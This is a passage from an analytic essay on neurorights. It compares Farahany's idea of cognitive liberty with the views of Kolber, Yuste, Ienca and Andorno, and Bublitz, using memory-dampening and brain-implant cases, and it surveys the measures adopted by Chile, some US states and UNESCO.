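The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, discussed memory dampening in its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy*. According to Kolber, its members worried that dampening might keep people from coming to terms with trauma, alter their identities and make their experience of life less genuine. The Council sympathized with people whose memories ruined their lives and did not recommend a ban, but it warned that helping them might mean "compromising the truthfulness of how they remember".

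In *To whom do our Memories Belong?*, Nicolaou and Mecacci (2022) similarly warn that altering even one memory could significantly change how a person understands herself and weaken the psychological continuity between her past and present selves.

This is a real risk, but trauma can do the same. Someone who panics whenever she hears a certain song has also become a different person, and she didn't choose to. Her fear also doesn't accurately reflect how dangerous the song is. If dampening reduced her panic but left her knowledge of the assault intact, she might see the world more accurately. The Council's concern is more persuasive when applied to a drug that also removed her memory of facts, or left her thinking the assault hadn't mattered much.

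One Council member, the theologian Gilbert Meilaender, thought it might be better to struggle, with other people's help, to fit painful experiences into the story of one's life. Kolber answers that some experiences have almost no redeeming value. After a 1978 plane crash in San Diego, desk clerks and baggage handlers had to collect the bodies, and many were too distraught to return to work. He adds that a drug might help someone reach acceptance in two years instead of ten.

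Kolber's reply is a good argument against banning the drug, but it does not show that Meilaender would be wrong to refuse it for himself. Though the Council's concerns are poor grounds for stopping other people from dampening their memories, they are useful to Farahany because a plaintiff might give such reasons for keeping her own.

Meilaender also doubted that anyone could make this decision wisely so soon after a trauma. Kolber points out that doctors ask badly shaken accident victims to consent to amputations, and that people often take preventive treatment without knowing whether they will become ill. These comparisons are enough to justify letting the woman accept the drug. But holding a refusal against her years later is much harsher, because she made it within hours of an assault, when nobody could tell her whether she would need the drug.

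### When other people need the memory

Kolber defends what he calls "freedom of memory", a group of rights to control one's own memories, including a limited right to dampen them. He opposes broad restrictions on dampening but accepts narrower ones, particularly when a memory is evidence. The victim of a violent crime bears nearly all the pain of remembering it, while everyone benefits if her testimony helps convict a dangerous man. If victims considered only their own interests, Kolber argues, they might dampen more memories than would be good for society.

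Existing law might punish some people who weaken their memories. Kolber imagines a robbery victim who takes a powerful memory-dampening drug to relieve his distress, although he knows it will ruin his testimony at the coming trial. Some courts have held that a person can obstruct justice without intending to, if he knew or should have foreseen that his actions would have that effect. Kolber doubts that prosecutors would charge someone who took the drug in good faith, and thinks the victim might be able to plead medical necessity. Such a prosecution would also be hard to reconcile with Farahany's requirement that exceptions to cognitive liberty be narrowly tailored, at least if the police could have recorded the victim's account first.

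A recording could conflict with a criminal defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. Suppose the woman gives the police a statement, takes the drug and can no longer remember the details at trial. In the notes to her draft, Farahany collects rulings on witnesses who have forgotten. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a witness's earlier identification of the defendant even though the witness could no longer explain its basis, because the defence had been able to ask about the memory loss. Most later courts have taken the same approach, though a few judges have suggested that total amnesia might be different. These notes are research for an unfinished paper, not Farahany's conclusions, but the rulings suggest that a dampened memory would rarely keep a witness out of court.

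A jury might still believe her less. Kolber expects that witnesses with hazy memories could usually testify, but that the other side might call an expert to explain what the drug had done. If the drug had removed only her fear, she might remember everything and describe it so calmly that jurors wondered whether it had happened.

The same difficulty arises in her lawsuit for damages. If she dampens her memory, the attacker's lawyer may say she has destroyed evidence, and courts often let a jury assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party who destroyed it. If she keeps her memory so that she can testify, the lawyer may say she should have dampened it and ask the court to cut her damages by 60,000 dollars. Courts should not allow both arguments. A woman who needs her memory to prove her case has a good reason to keep it, even if judges never recognise a right to cognitive liberty.

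## How does her position differ from that of other neurorights advocates?

Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect the brain and mind. Most people who campaign for them worry about what companies, governments or hackers might do to other people's brains. Farahany shares that worry, but she also defends people's right to change their own brains. Other leading advocates either say less about such changes or want more control over them.

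Neurorights advocates who agree about mind-reading by employers could still disagree sharply over a hypothetical case in which a healthy 45-year-old interpreter wants a brain implant to help her memorise vocabulary. The implant costs 80,000 dollars, and one recipient in ten became noticeably more impulsive in trials. She understands and accepts that risk.

In Farahany's view, the interpreter has the right to decide, because cognitive liberty covers both enhancing and diminishing one's brain, and this implant might do both. A government could still require the manufacturer to test the device and the surgeon to explain how it might affect her personality. It could forbid the operation only if it had a strong societal interest and a narrowly tailored law.

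Farahany gives consent similar weight when she discusses "dream incubation", in which researchers play sounds to half-awake people to influence their dreams. She told the Carnegie Council that advertisers should not do this to people without their consent, but that she did not object to people consenting to it for therapy "or really for any purpose".

The right Farahany defends would not oblige anyone to help, so the interpreter would still need a manufacturer willing to supply the device and a surgeon willing to operate.

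### Yuste's limits on augmentation

The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste is probably the best-known campaigner for neurorights. In May 2017, he and a group of neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers met at Columbia University to discuss the ethics of neurotechnology and AI. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017) sets out the group's recommendations on privacy, identity and agency, augmentation, and bias.

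The group, which used "augmentation" to mean enhancement, expected people to feel pressure to adopt enhancing devices, and feared new kinds of discrimination and an arms race between militaries. They called for national and international guidelines "to set limits on the augmenting neurotechnologies that can be implemented" and to define where people could use them, as countries were doing for gene editing.

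They did not propose a general ban and, like Farahany in the smart drugs debate, warned that outright bans could drive a technology underground. Unlike Farahany, they would have regulators first decide, after public debate, which enhancements to allow, and the interpreter could choose among those. Under Farahany's default rule, the interpreter could choose any enhancement unless regulators justified prohibiting it.

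The group also wanted to limit what people could do for money. They compared selling neural data to selling organs, and suggested limits on people being paid to have neural activity written into their brains. If the interpreter's agency offered her a 20,000-dollar bonus to get the implant, such a rule might stop her from accepting. Farahany's default rule does not clearly settle the matter, because she could still refuse the offer.

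The German legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz thinks the comparison with organs is absurd. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), he points out that people can copy data but not kidneys, and asks why a company shouldn't buy brain recordings from gamers to improve its software. This is a good reply about data, but it doesn't work as well for implants, because someone who accepts money to have her brain altered can't keep a copy of the original.

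### Agreement on privacy, less on access

The Neurorights Initiative, the campaign associated with Yuste, later proposed five rights, which Bublitz quotes in full: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, equal access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias. The right to free will corresponds roughly to what the 2017 group called agency.

Farahany and Yuste largely agree about privacy. The 2017 group wanted neural data to stay private unless a person actively chose to share it, and favoured methods that process data on the user's own device. Farahany told Duke Law Magazine that she would like all brain data to stay on the device until new data overwrites it. She also sees a drawback, because scientists could use the data to study dementia and depression.

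The right to augmentation shows that the campaign isn't against enhancement. It calls for guidelines that "guarantee equality of access to all citizens". Bublitz asks whether this means providing access or making access equal. A government could make access equal by buying the 80,000-dollar implant for everyone who wanted one, or by letting nobody have it, which would leave the interpreter without one.

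Farahany also wants brain-altering substances to be equally available, but under her default rule, people are free to use a device before everyone can afford it. In Nautilus' *Will Neurotech Force Us to Update Human Rights?* (2022), she describes a "positive right to make choices" about one's mental experiences, giving enhancements and access to technology as examples. Philosophers often use "positive right" for a claim that someone else must provide something. Farahany seems to mean mainly the freedom to choose, since she doesn't say who would have to provide the technology or pay for it.

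### May the law protect someone's identity from her own choices?

The 2017 group took the effects of implants on personality seriously, with good reason. Yuste and Goering describe a man who had used a brain stimulator for seven years to treat his depression. He had begun to wonder whether his behaviour towards other people came from the device, his illness or something deeper about himself. "It blurs to the point where I'm not sure … frankly, who I am," he said.

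The group wanted international treaties to protect identity and agency as basic human rights. They worried about companies, governments and others who would try to give people new capabilities. They also wanted people to have a right to learn how a device might affect their minds, because consent forms typically described only the physical risks of surgery. If the interpreter read a form that described those effects too and went ahead, it would be odd to say that she had lost her agency.

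The Initiative's later wording is stricter. Its right to personal identity calls for boundaries "to prohibit technology from disrupting the sense of self", with no exception for people who consent. Bublitz asks whether a right that stopped people from blending with digital technology would be a right or a duty.

One could answer that some rights protect people even from their own agreements, as when the law stops anyone from selling herself into slavery. But slavery puts one person under another's control, and the interpreter would still run her own life after the operation. The comparison would be fairer if the manufacturer could change her moods remotely, but a law could forbid that feature without forbidding the implant.

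The case of the man with the stimulator suggests a better reason for caution. If a device can make it hard for someone to tell whether she has changed, her own satisfaction is weak evidence that she hasn't. Regulators could require trials to ask both recipients and their families about changes in personality, and require implants that a doctor can switch off. These rules would help the interpreter make a better decision and let her reverse it, so they fit Farahany's position more easily than a ban does.

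### Ienca and Andorno defend the right to refuse

Also in 2017, the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Their paper, *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, begins with an earlier definition by Bublitz, under which cognitive liberty includes both altering one's mental states with neurotechnology and refusing to. They write that cognitive liberty "in its positive sense" is a prerequisite of the other three rights.

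They then deal "exclusively" with the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology, and their conclusion endorses cognitive liberty only in this negative form. They don't argue against a freedom to use the technology, but don't ask the law to recognise it.

The right to psychological continuity would not stop the interpreter from changing herself, even though it protects her habitual thoughts, preferences and choices, because it protects them only from "unconsented modification by third parties". It would apply if a hacker altered her implant's settings and made her more impulsive, even if she came to no harm. The right to mental integrity would apply only if the change caused her physical or psychological harm.

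Ienca and Andorno are less consistent about mental integrity. By their definition, an act threatens someone's mental integrity only if that person hasn't consented to it. Yet they discuss people who misuse brain stimulators on themselves, and patients who agree to deep brain stimulation that may do them more harm than good. A regulator could use those examples to argue for protecting the interpreter from her own decision. The definition is the safer guide to their view because they offer it as a test and mention the examples only briefly.

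Under their four rights, nobody could force the interpreter to get the implant. Once she had it, her husband could not have a doctor adjust it against her will because he preferred her old personality. But if her country banned the operation, she would have no clear grounds to complain.

Some later writers include the right to use neurotechnologies, which Ienca and Andorno left out. *Neurorights*, a 2026 paper on law reform in Brazil, presents the same four rights but defines cognitive liberty as covering "the use or refusal of neurotechnologies".

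### Bublitz is closer to Farahany, though not on implants

Bublitz has long defended both freedoms. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, credit him and Reinhard Merkel with a 2014 proposal for a legal right to mental self-determination. According to Ienca and Andorno, his version of cognitive liberty includes the freedom to change one's own mind and choose how to do so, protection against other people's interventions, and an obligation to promote cognitive liberty. The freedom to change one's own mind is very close to what Farahany means by self-determination over the brain. The obligation might go further than her default rule if it required a government to help people as well as leave them alone.

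But Bublitz is more cautious than Farahany about the interpreter's case. In *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have* (2025), an interview published by the Catalan university UOC, he credits advocates of cognitive liberty with helping psychedelic drugs return to medicine, but considers it an open question whether the idea extends beyond medical uses. He recommends strict regulation of consumer neurotechnology and "perhaps even a moratorium on non-medical brain implants". Under such a moratorium, the interpreter would have to wait, even though she is a competent adult who wants to alter her own mind.

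This is consistent with his earlier view, since someone can believe in a right to alter one's brain and still think that companies know too little about operating on healthy people. Farahany also accepts that strong enough interests can override self-determination. But she wants restrictions to be narrowly tailored, which counts against suspending every non-medical implant when regulators could assess each one separately. She and Bublitz would disagree here mainly about how much evidence of safety a state may demand before it lets adults take a risk.

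### What have governments adopted?

Chile was the first country to act on neurorights, and Bublitz writes that its legislature apparently followed the Neurorights Initiative's advice. According to *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*, Chile's Congress voted in April 2021 to amend the constitution in support of people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment requires lawmakers to set conditions and restrictions on the use of technology on people, and to protect brain activity and information from it. *Neurorights in the Constitution* reports that critics have called the reforms vague and premature. Even if Chilean courts made the reforms precise, they would mostly protect people from others. The courts could not easily turn a clause about restricting technology into a right to an implant.

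American states have focused on data. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws cover, and other states have since followed. These laws limit what a company may do with recordings from the interpreter's implant, but they don't affect whether she may have one.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has adopted the broadest measure. Farahany and the French neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss chaired the expert group that developed it, according to UNESCO's announcement, which Infomediu reposted as *Ethics of neurotechnology*. The group drew on more than 8,000 contributions from governments, companies, academics and civil society.

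The final text is not Farahany's alone. According to a timeline from Feinholz (2026), a UNESCO official, the experts finished a first draft in August 2024 and sent it to member states in September. Governments commented on it until the end of the year, and experts from some 80 countries met in May 2025 for the intergovernmental stage. Member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology that November. It is non-binding guidance on which countries can base their own policies (UN News, 2025).

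The Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO summarise the Recommendation in a January 2026 brochure. On enhancement, the Recommendation calls on governments to make sure their policies do not worsen social inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. It also says that healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance. The brochure mentions no such rule for healthy adults.

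The Recommendation comes closest to Farahany's idea of self-determination where it promotes people's ability to make "free and informed decisions concerning their nervous system and mental health". This would support the interpreter's wish to decide for herself but doesn't give her a right to the implant. Her government could even use the reference to dignity against her if it believed that merging healthy people with machines was undignified.

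The Recommendation also opposes explicit and implicit coercion, and says that workers must actively opt in to neurotechnology and be able to opt out at any time. In her book, Farahany rejects banning enhancers to prevent implicit coercion. UNESCO's approach is compatible with her view because it targets the pressure and leaves willing adults free to use the device. But it may not help the interpreter much if her competitors all get implants and win her clients, since no employer would be pressuring her.

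None of these measures gives an adult an enforceable right to alter her own brain. Chile and the American states mainly protect people from others. UNESCO goes a little further by encouraging free decisions, but lets each country decide which enhancements to permit.

### Does the mind need new rights?

Bublitz's *Novel Neurorights* is probably the strongest legal criticism of the neurorights project. He criticizes the Initiative's five rights and wants the lobbying for them to stop. Human rights limit what democratic majorities may decide, so anyone who proposes a new one needs a good reason to restrict voters' choices. He also fears that adding rights too freely would weaken them all.

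The Initiative's reason was that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not address neurotechnology, because its drafters could hardly have imagined it in 1948. Bublitz replies that drafters write human rights in general terms so that courts can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. He argues that a right to privacy already covers the mind unless someone can show why the mind should be an exception. He quotes an American article from 1890, which said that the common law let each person decide how far to share his "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions".

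Bublitz then tests the five rights against criteria that the international lawyer Philip Alston suggested in 1984. A new human right should protect something fundamentally important, add to existing law rather than just repeat it, be capable of attracting very wide international agreement, and be precise enough to show who owes what to whom. Bublitz thinks a right to mental privacy repeats existing law, and rights to identity and free will are too vague. He thinks a right to augmentation would not attract enough agreement, because people in different cultures reasonably disagree about nature, the sanctity of the body and the importance of the self. He would rather let countries try different rules.

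Ienca and Andorno applied the same criteria to their own list and concluded that it met them. They argued that cognitive liberty underlies every other freedom, so existing rights cannot replace it. Their argument is a good reason to think cognitive liberty is important, but it doesn't include a case in which existing rights would lead to the wrong result.

When Wendell Wallach, her interviewer at the Carnegie Council, suggested that governments would see cognitive liberty as a new right, Farahany said that declaring it would be new but updating the three rights that underlie it would not. Bublitz also prefers reinterpreting existing rights and told UOC that international bodies are right to pursue this approach, so he and Farahany largely agree on mental privacy.

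Her reply is weaker on the freedom to change one's own brain, because turning a right of peoples into a right of individuals would create a new right, whatever UN bodies called it. Farahany also told Wallach that she finds "rare unanimity" when she explains the technology and the risks of brain transparency. That is encouraging for mental privacy, but people who agree that employers shouldn't read minds may still disagree about selling memory implants to healthy adults.

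Another difficulty, Bublitz notes, is that three international agreements already regulate most drugs people use for enhancement. If the UN Human Rights Committee declared that healthy adults may take Adderall, governments would still have treaty obligations to control it. Farahany could answer that her right allows controls that serve a strong enough interest. That would make the right easier for governments to accept, but many would say their drug laws already meet the test. She might make faster progress in a single country, where a court could require the legislature to justify one ban at a time.
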